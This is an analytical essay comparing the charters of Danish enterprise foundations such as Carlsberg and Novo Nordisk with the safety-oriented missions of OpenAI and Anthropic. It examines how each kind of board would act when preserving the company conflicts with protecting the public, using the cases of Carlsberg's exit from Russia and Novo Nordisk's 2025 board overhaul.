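# Foundation Charters That Preserve a Company and AI Missions Meant to Prevent Public Catastrophe

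## What a foundation charter and an AI mission each ask of a board

An enterprise foundation, which scholars also call an industrial or commercial foundation, is a legal entity that controls a company and has no owners. Its founding document, the charter, sets its purpose, and a board runs it on those terms. Enterprise foundations are most common in northern and central Europe, where they control the brewer Carlsberg, the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the shipping group Maersk and the watchmaker Rolex. They matter most in Denmark, where, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Background*, foundation-owned companies had more than 300,000 employees and made up 60 per cent of the main share index around 2010.

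OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build advanced AI systems, have a comparable arrangement. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's operating company. At Anthropic, trustees with no financial stake in the business elect a majority of the directors. Both companies have missions directed at humanity as a whole, which may require them to slow down or lose money to prevent a disaster that would harm the public.

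*The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) treats the Danish and American arrangements as cases of one phenomenon, and their organisation charts do look much alike. The arrangements are less alike when preserving the company and keeping other people safe require different decisions.

### How a founder gives a company away

The founder signs a declaration giving shares in a company to a new foundation. An auditor values the shares, the founder writes the charter, and the board registers the foundation with the authorities. In Denmark, the foundation becomes a legal person on registration and owns the shares from then on. It needs assets of at least 300,000 kroner (about €40,000). According to Ørberg, Lilja and Hansen (2024) in *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe*, Danish law requires an irrevocable separation between the founder and the assets,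 and no outsider may hold property rights in the foundation. The founder may sit on the board, but the founder and family members together may not form a majority. Other countries are less strict. Austria, for example, allows a founder to reserve the right to revoke the foundation, according to the European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundation Model Law* (2025), a template for national legislators.

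Some founders give their company to a foundation because they have no heirs or want to save inheritance tax. An outright gift also solves another problem, which Thomsen (2012) explains with a thought experiment in *What Do We Know (and Not Know) about Industrial Foundations?* An entrepreneur wants her wealth to stay in the company after her death. If she burned her share certificates, the remaining shareholders would own the whole company and could pay the money out to themselves. Managers might also take some of it as higher salaries. She needs a recipient that nobody can raid and that will hold the shares and vote as she wished.

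A foundation has no shareholders or members, so no one can claim its profits or vote out its directors, as shareholders in an ordinary company can. It may earn profits but may not give them to the people who control it, a rule economists call the non-distribution constraint. It can spend its money only on the purposes in its charter. The board is the highest authority and usually picks its own new members. A supervisor, a government agency in Denmark and a court in some other countries, checks that the board obeys the law and the charter, but does not judge whether its business decisions are good.

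A foundation usually controls its company as any large shareholder would, by voting at the general meeting where shareholders elect the company's directors. The company keeps its own board and managers. The foundation may need to own only a small part of the company to control it, because many foundation-owned companies issue A shares with many votes, which the foundation keeps, and B shares with few votes, which the public can buy. Suppose a company has 25 A shares with ten votes each and 75 B shares with one vote each. A foundation holding all the A shares has a quarter of the capital and 250 of the 325 votes, or 77 per cent.

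Eldar and Ørberg report that a holding company of the Novo Nordisk Foundation has 25 per cent of the rights to profit in Novonesis, a biotechnology firm, and 63 per cent of the votes. The split is reversed at the German engineering group Bosch, where the charitable foundation has 94 per cent of the rights to profit and a separate entity holds 93 per cent of the votes.

### What a charter can put first

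A charter's purpose clause defines what the foundation exists to do. According to Copenhagen Business School's *What is Enterprise Foundations?*, the typical aims are to secure the company's long-term survival and independence and to support philanthropy. These aims are usually compatible, but they can conflict, and then it matters which one the founder put first.

Survival means that the firm stays in business. A charter may add that it should keep its name, remain in its industry or keep its headquarters at home. Thomsen suggests that survival is a fair first guess at what foundation-owned firms try to maximise. A profit-maximising owner with shares in fifty companies can accept a gamble that might bankrupt one of them if the expected return is high enough, but an owner whose purpose is the survival of one company will often refuse it. Foundation-owned companies hold more equity relative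 to their assets than other firms, as a cautious owner would want. This evidence is a little weak, since companies that can pay for their own growth are also the most likely to stay under a foundation.

Independence means that nobody else gains control of the company. A charter can protect it by requiring the foundation to keep a majority of the votes. A firm in difficulty might survive only as a division of a larger rival, so a board that puts independence first may reject a rescue that a board concerned only with survival would accept. During the pharmaceutical mergers of the 1990s and 2000s, the Novo Nordisk Foundation's board refused to give up control of its struggling company unless clear evidence showed that a sale would leave the foundation much better off.

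The beneficiaries are the people or causes that receive the foundation's money, such as scientists, schoolchildren or the founder's descendants. Where they come first, the company is a source of income, and the board may replace it with a better one. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, once owned all of the drug company Wellcome. The company needed to reinvest its earnings, but the charity needed steady income for its grants and had all its assets in one business. Its trustees reduced the holding and sold the last of it to a competitor, Glaxo, in March 1995. The sale ended the company's independence. The trust later became one of the largest nonprofits in Europe, with a diversified portfolio, and Eldar and Ørberg present the sale as a sensible choice for the charity.

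The European Law Institute's model law would let a founder combine public, private and business purposes and rank them. If the charter does not rank them, the board balances them. These choices affect when the board can sell the company. A foundation whose only purpose is to make grants can sell its company without changing its charter. If a foundation's only purpose is to own the business and its charter obliges it to keep the company, the model law would permit a sale only if the board could show with a high degree of certainty that the sale would serve the company and its stakeholders. A public authority would also have to agree.

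National laws differ on whether running a company is a proper purpose for a foundation. Sweden seems to accept a foundation whose only purpose is to run a company, while the prevailing view in Germany is that a foundation's assets must serve some purpose beyond themselves. France, Spain and Portugal require a public purpose but appear to allow a clause that obliges the foundation to keep a particular business.

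### Fiduciary duties, trusts and benefit corporations

A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of someone who manages another's affairs to act loyally and carefully. What it requires depends largely on whom or what the manager serves. The director of an ordinary company owes loyalty to the company and, in practice, to its shareholders' interest in its value, while the director of a foundation owes loyalty to the foundation and its purpose. Two careful and honest directors could therefore receive the same offer to buy the same company, and one would have to accept it while the other would have to refuse.

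English-speaking countries mostly lack the self-owning foundation and use the charitable trust instead. A donor transfers property to trustees, who hold it for a charitable purpose and may not treat it as their own. A trust is not a legal person, so the trustees legally own any shares. The European Law Institute describes a charitable trust with an irrevocable gift of company shares as a working equivalent of an enterprise foundation, because the people in charge have much the same duties in both. The Wellcome Trust was one example, and the trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company for the benefit of a school is another.

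A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is an American for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Because the directors must balance these interests rather than rank them, they have wide room to decide how much each should count. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's operating company, which OpenAI says must advance its mission and consider all stakeholders. Since October 2025, OpenAI's mission has come before profit in matters of safety and security but not elsewhere, according to a comparison in the *november update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group.

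### Harm that falls on outsiders

External harm is a loss that falls on people who neither own a firm nor deal with it. Shareholders chose to invest and can sell, and customers can go elsewhere, but someone who lives downwind of a chemical plant may have made no choice about it. The usual remedy is to make the firm pay for the damage, which gives its managers a reason to prevent it, and to add regulation where payment would come too late.

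However, a bankrupt company cannot pay out more than it has, and its shareholders generally lose no more than they invested, so damage beyond that point costs the firm nothing.

In a hypothetical case, a company worth $10 billion can launch a product that will earn it $500 million but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage to strangers and bankrupting the company. The expected cost to the company is 1 per cent of $10 billion, or $100 million, so the launch looks profitable. The expected cost to the strangers is 1 per cent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, which is twenty times what the company stands to gain.

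A board that put survival first might well refuse this launch, because it would dislike a 1 per cent chance of ruin more than a profit-seeking board would. So a company-preserving charter can protect the public to some extent, as a by-product. But the protection would not increase with the potential harm. The board would be just as cautious about $10 billion of damage as about $1 trillion, since either would destroy the company. Now suppose that holding the product back would let a competitor get ahead, with a 5 per cent chance that the company fails as a result. A board that cared only about survival would launch, because 1 per cent is less than 5, even though the danger to the public would be the same as before.

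The European Law Institute lists six arguments for enterprise foundations, among them long-term ownership and better treatment of employees, and five against, among them weak accountability. None of the eleven concerns a loss to outsiders larger than the company could pay. Writers on these foundations have had little reason to discuss such losses, perhaps because brewers and watchmakers seldom cause them.

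### Where the two mandates part

Under a charter meant to preserve the company, the end of the firm counts as failure. A charter that puts beneficiaries first softens this a little, because a sale at a good price keeps their income safe, but a closure that leaves them with nothing is still a failure. A board whose mission is to prevent catastrophe could shut the company down, wipe out its investors and still have fulfilled the mission, if that was necessary to avert the disaster. OpenAI went some way in this direction in its 2018 Charter, where it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Such a mission doesn't make closure the right choice in general, since a board may decide, perhaps correctly, that the public is safer with the company in business.

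Eldar and Ørberg draw the nearest distinction in the literature, between companies that a nonprofit holds for their income and companies that it holds so the business itself will pursue a social mission. They put Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg in the income group. The social group includes Anthropic and, before its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI. This distinction is useful, but the social group also includes Greyston Bakery, an American firm that hires people without interviews or background checks and whose mission would stop if it closed. Even Lloyd's Register, a British company whose mission is safety in shipping and other industries, has to stay in business to pursue that mission, because it does so by selling inspection and certification. A mission to prevent a catastrophe is unusual because closing the company could, in some circumstances, be the way to fulfil it.

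This difference doesn't mean that foundations are more selfish than AI companies. Most enterprise foundations give money away, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation made about $1.2 billion of grants in 2024. Founders who put the firm first may also believe that its jobs and products are its main service to society. The European Law Institute argues for that view, but its project's funders included the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Carlsberg Foundation, which have an obvious interest in it. AI companies also have investors who want a return.

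Foundation charters and AI missions differ in which goal a board must sacrifice when goals conflict. Thomsen found that most industrial foundations combine business and charitable goals, and that in many of them the business comes first. Such a foundation can give generously for a century without ever having to choose between its company and public safety. If it did have to choose, its board's options would be limited. Danish directors may act only in the foundation's interest and in line with its charter, as Ørberg and colleagues explain, and the authorities must approve any decision that could put the foundation's existence at risk. A board that wanted to close a lawful, profitable business to protect outsiders could do so only if the purpose clause allowed it.

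## How the Carlsberg charter protects the brewery

The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg since the 1880s, longer than any other foundation has controlled an industrial company. Its charter protects the brewery mainly by forbidding the foundation's board to give up control. The charter's purpose clause does not mention the brewery's survival. The foundation has loosened the rule on control three times so the company could grow.

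### From full ownership to a majority of votes

J.C. Jacobsen, who started the brewery in 1847, set up the foundation in September 1876 and promised it one million kroner. Its first task was to run the Carlsberg Laboratory, which studied the science of brewing. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters has elected the foundation's board from its members ever since, according to the Carlsberg Foundation's *Ownership of Carlsberg A/S* (2024). The foundation inherited Jacobsen's brewery when he died in 1887. In 1902 his son Carl and Carl's wife Ottilia gave it their brewery, New Carlsberg, and the foundation ran the two as one business until 1970.

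In 1970 Carlsberg merged with Tuborg, another Danish brewer. The merged company would have other shareholders, so an addendum to the charter required the foundation to own at least 51 per cent of the share capital. This kept the company under the foundation's control but made it expensive for the foundation when the company grew by issuing shares. If the company issued 10 billion kroner of new shares, a foundation already at the 51 per cent minimum would have to buy 5.1 billion kroner's worth, and most of the foundation's income came from the company's dividends.

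An amendment in 2000 made mergers easier by allowing the board, in certain circumstances, to give up the foundation's control of the brewing business if the foundation kept significant influence over it. That year the listed parent company, Carlsberg A/S, moved its brewing into a subsidiary, and the Norwegian group Orkla took 40 per cent of it. The amendment went further than this deal required, since the parent kept the other 60 per cent. Carlsberg bought Orkla out in 2004, but the permission is still in the charter.

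In 2007 the foundation reduced its minimum holding to just over 25 per cent of the capital, provided that it kept at least 51 per cent of the votes. This let Carlsberg issue shares without the foundation having to buy its proportion of them. Carlsberg did so in 2008 to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle, which it bought jointly with Heineken and divided up. Carlsberg's part included the other half of Baltic Beverages Holding, a Russian brewing group that it already half owned and would later lose.

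The foundation dropped the 25 per cent floor in 2013, again so that the company could raise more money, and since then the rule has concerned only votes. The foundation now holds about 29 per cent of the capital and 76 per cent of the votes, according to the Carlsberg Foundation's *Our purposes* (2025). It could sell many of its shares and still comply. Carlsberg's *Generalforsamlingsprotokollat* (2022), the minutes of that year's general meeting, gives the face value of the A shares as 674 million kroner and that of the B shares as 2,163 million. An A share has ten times the votes of a B share, so counting one vote per krone of A shares and a tenth of a vote per krone of B shares gives about 890 million votes. The foundation could hold the required 51 per cent with A shares that have a face value of 454 million kroner, or 16 per cent of the capital.

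### What the charter still protects

The current charter of the Carlsberg Foundation dates from February 2022. Article 2.2 lists the foundation's four purposes: grants to the Carlsberg Laboratory, support for the sciences and humanities, a museum of national history at Frederiksborg Castle, and socially beneficial causes, which the foundation supports through a department called the Tuborg Foundation. The charter does not address the brewery until article 7, which sets out how the board must use the foundation's shares in it.

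Article 7.1.1, the strictest rule, requires the foundation to have at least 51 per cent of the votes in Carlsberg A/S at all times. The foundation may not sell shares, give them away, vote for a capital increase or do anything else that would break this rule or risk breaking it.

This rule covers only the parent company. The next two clauses let the board approve a transfer of the brewing business to subsidiaries and then give up control of those subsidiaries through a share issue or a merger. The board may do this if it believes the step is necessary to preserve Carlsberg as a well-known beer brand and keep the business competitive. The foundation could then fully control a holding company that had only a minority stake in the beer business.

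Even then, article 7.1.4 obliges the foundation to keep enough influence to preserve the brand and continue beer production in Denmark. This requires much less than keeping the company independent. The board could let the business merge into a larger foreign group and still comply, as long as Carlsberg remained a well-known beer and some brewing continued in Denmark.

Article 7.1.5 contains what the foundation calls Jacobsen's "golden words". The breweries must always try to perfect the art of making beer, "regardless of immediate profit", and so set an example that keeps Danish brewing at a high level. The foundation must use its influence to make the company follow this as far as possible. This clause comes closest to putting a mission above money. It would allow directors to accept lower profits to make better beer, but it does not tell them to do so to protect people the company might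 harm.

The charter also forbids the foundation from ever selling a certain plot in Valby, a district of Copenhagen, or letting anyone run a pub on it.

Most Danish charters are more direct about the company than Carlsberg's. In *The Charters of Industrial Foundations*, Thomsen and Degn (2014) compared the charters of 118 Danish enterprise foundations in 2010 and 2014. They found that 66 per cent explicitly named securing the company as one of the foundation's goals in 2010, and 64 per cent did in 2014. They read Novo Nordisk's charter as making the company's welfare an explicit objective, but not Carlsberg's.

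They suggest that these percentages may understate how much the company matters, because some charters oblige a foundation to keep its company without calling this a goal. Carlsberg's charter is an example. The Carlsberg Foundation now lists long-term ownership of Carlsberg among its purposes, next to philanthropy, although article 2.2 does not include it.

The percentages are approximate, because the study was a working draft and its coding involved judgement. Thomsen and Degn counted the foundation behind Maersk as having a business goal because of its clauses on voting and investment, but elsewhere they wrote that its charter names no such objective. They also wrote that the Carlsberg Foundation had to own 51 per cent of the share capital, though it had dropped that rule in 2007. The Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk foundations helped fund the project.

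### Who can change the charter

Charters change quite often, although many founders want their wishes to last forever. Between 2010 and 2014, the share of charters that prohibited a sale of the company fell from 19 to 11 per cent, and the share that explicitly allowed one rose from 34 to 46 per cent.

Thomsen and Degn also summarise the Danish law that was to take effect in January 2015. A foundation's board proposes a change to the charter, and the supervising authority must approve it. A change to the foundation's purpose also needs permission from the Department of Civil Affairs at the Ministry of Justice. The authority can alter a clause on its own initiative if the clause has become impossible to carry out or clearly inappropriate.

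For Carlsberg, this authority is the Danish Business Authority, which receives the foundation's audited accounts. Danish law calls its checks on the board "legality supervision." The board also needs the authority's consent before any extraordinary transaction that might leave the foundation unable to comply with the charter. The charter explicitly applies this requirement to a sale of New Carlsberg's main building.

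The charter of Jacobsen's foundation is harder to change than the law requires. All five directors must agree on a proposed change, the Academy must adopt it, and the Business Authority must approve it. Changes that concern the laboratory also need the unanimous consent of the brewing company's board, and changes that affect the museum need the Danish monarch's approval.

The Academy's role is unusual, since 90 per cent of the charters in the study let the board choose at least some of its own members. This role gives the foundation an outside check, although the Academy has an interest of its own because it receives an annual grant from the foundation and has free use of three floors of the foundation's building in perpetuity.

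A few provisions are permanent. Nobody may change the name or objects of the Tuborg Foundation or abandon the laboratory's objectives. The 51 per cent voting rule is not permanent, so the foundation could loosen it again by the same procedure.

### Leaving Russia

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put pressure on Carlsberg to give up a profitable business for the sake of people who had no connection with the company. Carlsberg was more exposed to Russia than other western European makers of consumer goods, according to *Carlsberg Breweries A/S*, a business-school teaching case. Its subsidiary Baltika, Russia's biggest brewer, had 27 per cent of the market, eight breweries and 8,400 employees, according to Brauwelt's *Heineken and Carlsberg pull out of Russia* (2022), and in 2021 it made an operating profit of $100 million on revenue of about $958 million.

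The company first stopped new investment in Russia and exports to it, then all advertising there. On 22 March, Carlsberg (2022) confirmed that it would also stop making and selling its flagship brand in Russia. Baltika's other beers stayed on sale.

At the general meeting on 14 March, the chief executive, Cees 't Hart, told shareholders that Carlsberg was wary of hasty decisions and had a responsibility to its Russian employees. He said it would stay in Russia as long as that was responsible, and warned that its assets would fall into Russian hands if it withdrew. None of the shareholders who spoke about Russia demanded a full exit. A speaker for ATP, a large Danish pension fund, was reluctant to tell any company what to do, and an activist shareholder argued that closing the breweries would hurt ordinary Russians without helping Ukrainians.

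Carlsberg changed its position two weeks later, on 28 March. Heineken announced that day that it would leave Russia at a cost of about €400 million, and Carlsberg followed a couple of hours later, as Mellor (2022) reported for *Fortune*. In April, Carlsberg said in *Accounting impact of developments in Russia and Ukraine, and new earnings guidance* (2022) that it expected a sale to take up to twelve months.

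Carlsberg took more than two and a half years to leave Russia. Baltika, its subsidiary there, kept trading in the meantime, and its revenue rose by 28 per cent in 2022, according to Leave Russia, a project that tracks foreign companies in the country. Carlsberg announced a sale in June 2023, but on 16 July a presidential decree put Baltika under the temporary management of the Russian state. Carlsberg kept legal title to the shares. It ended Baltika's licences to make its brands and refused "a deal on unacceptable terms". The new chief executive, Jacob Aarup-Andersen, said the business had been "stolen", and told Prakash (2023) that the company had taken "the full hit".

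In December 2024, after the Russian state gave up control of Baltika, Carlsberg sold it to a company owned by two long-standing Baltika employees. Fortune (2024) reported that Carlsberg received an undisclosed sum in cash and Baltika's shares in Carlsberg's businesses in Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan.

Carlsberg put its loss at 47.75 billion kroner, or about $7 billion, but this overstates what the decision to leave Russia cost. According to Interfax's *Carlsberg recognizes $1 bln impairment of assets in Russia*, 41.5 billion kroner of it was currency and hedging losses that had built up since 2004. Under accounting rules, a company includes such losses in its results when it gives up a foreign business. The write-down of the Russian assets was about 7 billion kroner.

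The foundation said little in public about the exit from Russia. Carlsbergfondet's *Årsrapport 2022*, its annual report, records that the foundation and the company gave 75 million kroner to humanitarian work in Ukraine in March 2022, including 50 million from the foundation. The foundation also set aside another 5 million for researchers with links to Ukrainian universities. Its management reviews for 2022 and 2023 did not discuss the exit. In March 2026 the foundation's chair, Majken Schultz, spoke at a conference, and her slides for *150 år med langsigtet ejerskab* described Russia as "the difficult choice" and listed a total loss of 47 billion kroner.

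The foundation could nevertheless influence the decision. It had about three-quarters of the votes, and three of its directors, including Schultz, were up for re-election to the company's board at the March 2022 meeting.

The charter would have given these directors little guidance. Selling a foreign subsidiary did not affect the foundation's votes in Carlsberg A/S or brewing in Denmark. The duty to preserve the brand could have been a reason to leave, if staying was damaging Carlsberg's name, or a reason to stay in a large market. In their statements at the time, Carlsberg's managers spoke about the war, their employees and their assets, and did not appeal to the charter. Heineken, a family-controlled company with no such charter, made the same decision on the same day. Public pressure and competitors' behaviour therefore explain the exit at least as well as foundation ownership does.

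Carlsberg could also afford to leave. The foundation's dividends from the company rose from 963 million kroner in 2021 to 1,023 million in 2022 and 1,088 million in 2023, according to Carlsbergfondet's *Årsrapport 2023* and the previous year's report. The company later spent about 30 billion kroner on Britvic, a British soft-drinks maker. The exit is therefore weak evidence of how the foundation would act if protecting outsiders threatened the brewery. If the board believed that Carlsberg had to stop brewing in Denmark to keep the public safe, it would first have to persuade the Academy and the authorities to change the charter.

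### Rockwool's decision to stay

Rockwool, a Danish insulation maker, also has a foundation as a large shareholder, but the foundation does not hold a majority of the votes. The company chose to stay in Russia. In January 2026, President Putin signed a decree that transferred management of its four Russian factories to a small Moscow company with secret owners, as Colliander (2026) reported in *Vägrade lämna Ryssland*. Rockwool still formally owns the factories but has no influence over them.

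In June Rockwool's Russian subsidiary announced that it would spend 10 billion roubles, a little over 800 million kroner, to convert its production to supply the Russian military on a large scale (Elmelund, 2026, *Rockwools datterselskab vil nu levere massivt til russisk militær*). The Danish head office said it knew only what the media had reported. In August the subsidiary sued its parent for 660 million kroner, which it described as repayment of a loan (Trolle, 2026, *Rockwool sagsøgt i Rusland*). By October the subsidiary was preparing to drop the Rockwool name (Kommersant, 2026, *«Роквул» сменит название на «Р-Решения»*).

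Two Danish companies with foundations among their main owners made opposite decisions, and both lost control of their factories by decree. Rockwool kept its Russian income for longer, but the people now running its former factories plan to supply an army at war. An earlier sale might not have prevented this, because a Russian buyer could have made the same plans.

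## How the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced the company's board

Unlike the Carlsberg Foundation, which said little in public while its company left Russia, the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes openly. In the autumn of 2025 it replaced most of the board of Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and the foundation's chair also became the company's chair. The vote came 24 days after the announcement. The company was losing ground to a competitor, and the foundation wanted it to change faster.

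### The chain of control

The foundation owns all of Novo Holdings, an investment company that holds the foundation's shares in Novo Nordisk. The stake is 28.1 per cent of the shares and 77.3 per cent of the votes, according to a Novo Holdings fact sheet.

The two figures differ because each A share has ten times the votes of a B share, as at Carlsberg. Novo Nordisk's *Shares and Voting rights per 21 October 2025* (2025) puts the A shares at 24 per cent of the capital and 76 per cent of the votes. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, which do not trade on any exchange. It also owns some B shares, which add four percentage points to its share of the capital but only about one to its share of the votes. The other shareholders together own 72 per cent of the capital and have less than 23 per cent of the votes.

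Novo Holdings also manages other investments worth 238 billion kroner, so the foundation does not depend on the drug company for all its income. An ordinary charity in this position might sell its stake to spread the risk, as the Wellcome Trust did, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation is not allowed to.

### What the articles require

The current version of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter, called the *Articles of Association*, dates from September 2024. The first purpose in article 2 is "to provide a stable basis for the commercial and research activities" of Novo Nordisk, the biotechnology firm Novonesis and other companies in which Novo Holdings has a large stake. The other purposes are to support medical research, hospital research on diabetes in Denmark, and other scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Article 10 treats these as matters for grants, so the humanitarian purpose guides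 how the board spends money, but probably not how it votes the foundation's shares.

Article 4 protects the foundation's control. The foundation's shares in Novo Holdings "may not be divested for as long as the Foundation exists", and the foundation's board must prevent Novo Holdings from selling its A shares in Novo Nordisk or Novonesis. According to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, the company also could not give A and B shares equal votes, because this would violate the foundation's articles.

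As an exception, the foundation may give up control of either company through a share issue or a merger if its board considers this necessary to keep the business internationally competitive. The Danish foundation authority and two-thirds of the foundation's board must agree, and the foundation must still try to keep material influence. The 2020 version of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* contained the same exception but did not mention the authority's consent. Carlsberg's charter has a similar exception that allows a board to give up control of the brewing business so that it can compete. Neither exception mentions public safety as a reason.

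Article 3 concerns the companies' objects, the clauses in their own articles that define what business they may do. If someone proposes to narrow these objects, the foundation's board must "vote against any such proposals" unless two-thirds of its members and the Danish authorities have approved the change. The foundation holds 77 per cent of the votes, so it would defeat the proposal.

This rule would not stop Novo Nordisk from withdrawing a dangerous drug. The company's objects, as quoted in the 2020 articles, cover pharmaceutical, medical and technical products in general, so the company can drop a product without changing them. The rule could block a decision to leave a whole field for good and write this into the objects. If Novo Nordisk gave up drugs altogether, the foundation would probably also have to amend its own article 2, which describes the company as a drug maker, and that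 requires a unanimous board.

These provisions have a long history. Nordisk was founded in 1923 as a nonprofit insulin maker, and two years later Thorvald and Harald Pedersen started a rival company, Novo. According to *Foundation Ownership at Novo Nordisk* (Thomsen, 2016), the Pedersens set up a foundation in 1951 to support good causes and give their company the best possible base. The two companies and their foundations merged in 1989.

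### An owner at arm's length

Until 2025 the foundation mostly left the company alone. According to Thomsen, it had about 70 per cent of the votes but tried to use them unobtrusively. The foundation and its holding company aimed to hold only a few seats on Novo Nordisk's board, and the board could approve budgets and projects without asking them. A guiding principle was that nobody should sit on the boards of the foundation, the holding company and Novo Nordisk at the same time.

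In October 2024, the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Ownership* still promised "an arm's length relationship" with its companies. It said that the foundation nominated two members of each company's board and supported appointing chairs independent of the foundation. Thirteen months later, the foundation's chair was also leading Novo Nordisk's board.

### The autumn of 2025

Novo Nordisk's share price rose more than twentyfold between 2002 and 2015, far more than that of its American rival Eli Lilly. Lars Rebien Sørensen was chief executive for most of that time, and *Harvard Business Review* named him the world's best-performing chief executive in 2015. He became chair of the foundation in 2018.

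By November 2025 Novo Nordisk's shares had fallen 51 per cent that year, as Eli Lilly took market share in weight-loss drugs, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). The company had already appointed a new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, and on 10 September had announced a plan to transform the business. The foundation supported both decisions but disagreed with the company's board about who should oversee the plan.

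Novo Nordisk (2025) made the disagreement public on 21 October. The company's board had proposed adding a few directors with new skills and keeping most of the existing ones, while the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". Helge Lund, the company's chair, said the board had taken the foundation's majority of the votes into account and decided to call an extraordinary general meeting. Lund, the vice chair Henrik Poulsen and five independent directors would not stand for election. Kasim Kutay, a director with ties to the foundation, and the four employee-elected directors would stay.

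The same day, the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed Sørensen as the new chair, to serve for two or three years. He would help the new management regain "growth momentum" and find a successor who could lead the company into the 2030s. The foundation did not want to wait for the annual meeting in March, because the company operated in a fast-moving environment. Sørensen would remain chair of the foundation but step down as chair of Novo Holdings.

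Some investors objected. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, said it would abstain. The fund gave no reason, but Reuters reported that Sørensen's two roles worried some investors. The California State Teachers' Retirement System planned to vote against the changes, according to Bloomberg's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025). One of the foundation's candidates, Mikael Dolsten, withdrew before the meeting, and the foundation left his seat empty. Novo Nordisk (2025) said the new board would look for more candidates before March.

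The objections could not change the result, because Sørensen would have won by more than three to one even if every shareholder except the foundation had voted against him. The Norwegian fund had held 1.79 per cent of the company in June, worth $5.54 billion, but if these were all B shares, they carried about 0.6 per cent of the votes.

At the meeting on 14 November, shareholders elected Sørensen as chair, Cees de Jong as vice chair, and Britt Meelby Jensen and Stephan Engels as directors (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Sørensen told them that his first task was to support the management's plans "to regain its competitive leadership". He also promised to attend to all shareholders' interests and to talk to the minority.

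For the next four months, only two of the five shareholder-elected directors were independent, according to the *Corporate governance* chapter of Novo Nordisk's annual report. Sørensen remained chair when shareholders elected three more independent directors in March 2026, restoring an independent majority of five out of eight.

### Results since the overhaul

The company's position has since improved, though it is still weaker than its managers would like. In the third quarter of 2026, sales rose by 4 per cent at constant exchange rates and adjusted operating profit rose by 27 per cent, to 31.7 billion kroner, according to trend's *Starke Wegovy-Nachfrage beschert Novo Nordisk Gewinnsprung* (2026). Sales of obesity drugs grew by 22 per cent, and a new Wegovy pill brought in about 5.4 billion kroner. The company had expected full-year sales and adjusted profit to fall by as much as 6 per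 cent, but now expects both to end between 2 per cent down and 2 per cent up. Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026) reported that the shares rose 4.5 per cent on the news.

The adjusted figure leaves out large write-downs. According to a summary of Novo Nordisk's *Novo raises full-year outlook on continued GLP-1 momentum*, the company wrote down 8.7 billion kroner for an experimental drug and for manufacturing, and operating profit including these write-downs fell by 9 per cent. In September the company had shortened its everyday name to Novo and announced a new approach to its culture while trying to recover its position in obesity drugs, according to KSL's *Novo Nordisk rebrands as 'Novo', announces cultural reset* (2026).

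It is hard to say how much the new board contributed to the recovery. Doustdar and his plan were in place before the foundation intervened, and the Wegovy pill must have been well advanced under the old directors, because a drug takes years to develop.

### Speed in the service of competition

The overhaul shows that a foundation with a majority of the votes can replace a company's directors within weeks, even when large investors object. Those investors cannot vote out the foundation's own directors in response. A foundation that wanted to stop a dangerous product could use the same power.

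The Novo Nordisk Foundation removed directors who, in its view, were changing the company too slowly, and it did so because a competitor had got ahead. An owner who wanted a safety halt would use the same power for the opposite purpose, removing directors who were moving too fast and accepting that competitors might get ahead. The foundation was acting in line with its articles, since a company that keeps losing its market does not provide a good "stable basis."

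The foundation's interests and the public's would often coincide if a product turned out to be harmful. In 1969 *The Lancet*, a medical journal, questioned the safety of the enzymes that Novo sold for use in detergents. Sales fell, which gave the company a strong reason to take the question seriously. American health authorities concluded in 1971 that the enzymes were safe. The people thought to be at risk had included buyers of the detergents, who could stop buying them. An owner that aims to preserve the company has less reason to act when the people at risk are not customers and the product continues to sell.

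### How typical Novo is

Few foundation-owned companies resemble Novo Nordisk. It is one of the three largest companies in Denmark, and Thomsen found that its workforce had grown by about 12 per cent a year over the long run. He attributed its success partly to insulin being difficult and expensive to make, so few new competitors enter the market. The board overhaul was also unusual for a foundation-owned company. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018), a review of the research up to that point, reports that such companies replace their managers and directors less often than other companies do.

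Economic theory gives several reasons to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly. Their main owner has no personal profit motive, nobody can take them over and dismiss poor managers, and the foundation often has much of its wealth in one firm. Researchers have tested this mostly with regressions that compare the profitability of foundation-owned and other companies, adjusting for size, industry and period.

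The earliest study in Thomsen's review drew its sample from the 300 largest non-financial companies in Denmark between 1982 and 1992. It found no significant difference between foundation-owned companies and others in sales growth or in returns on equity and assets, but the foundation-owned companies' earnings fluctuated less. Thomsen and Rose then studied 171 companies on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange from 1996 to 1999, including 20 controlled by foundations. Those 20 did about as well as the rest in risk-adjusted stock returns, accounting returns and market value relative to assets.

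Hansmann and Thomsen found a more mixed result in 2013. They compared foundation-controlled companies in Denmark and Sweden with listed Nordic companies from 2003 to 2009. Listed foundation-controlled companies earned higher returns on assets than the comparison group, while unlisted ones did worse than listed companies of similar size in the same industry. Both kinds grew more slowly and had steadier earnings.

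The same two researchers proposed managerial distance, a measure of how far a foundation and its company operate as separate organisations. Distance is greater when different people sit on the two boards, when the company has outside shareholders, or when the foundation has charitable aims. In theory, a separate foundation board can judge the company more objectively. The better results of listed companies fit this theory but do not prove it, because successful companies are also more likely to be able to list. By this measure, Novo Nordisk moved closer to its foundation in 2025, when one person became chair of both. The foundation evidently preferred direct control to distance, at least for two or three years.

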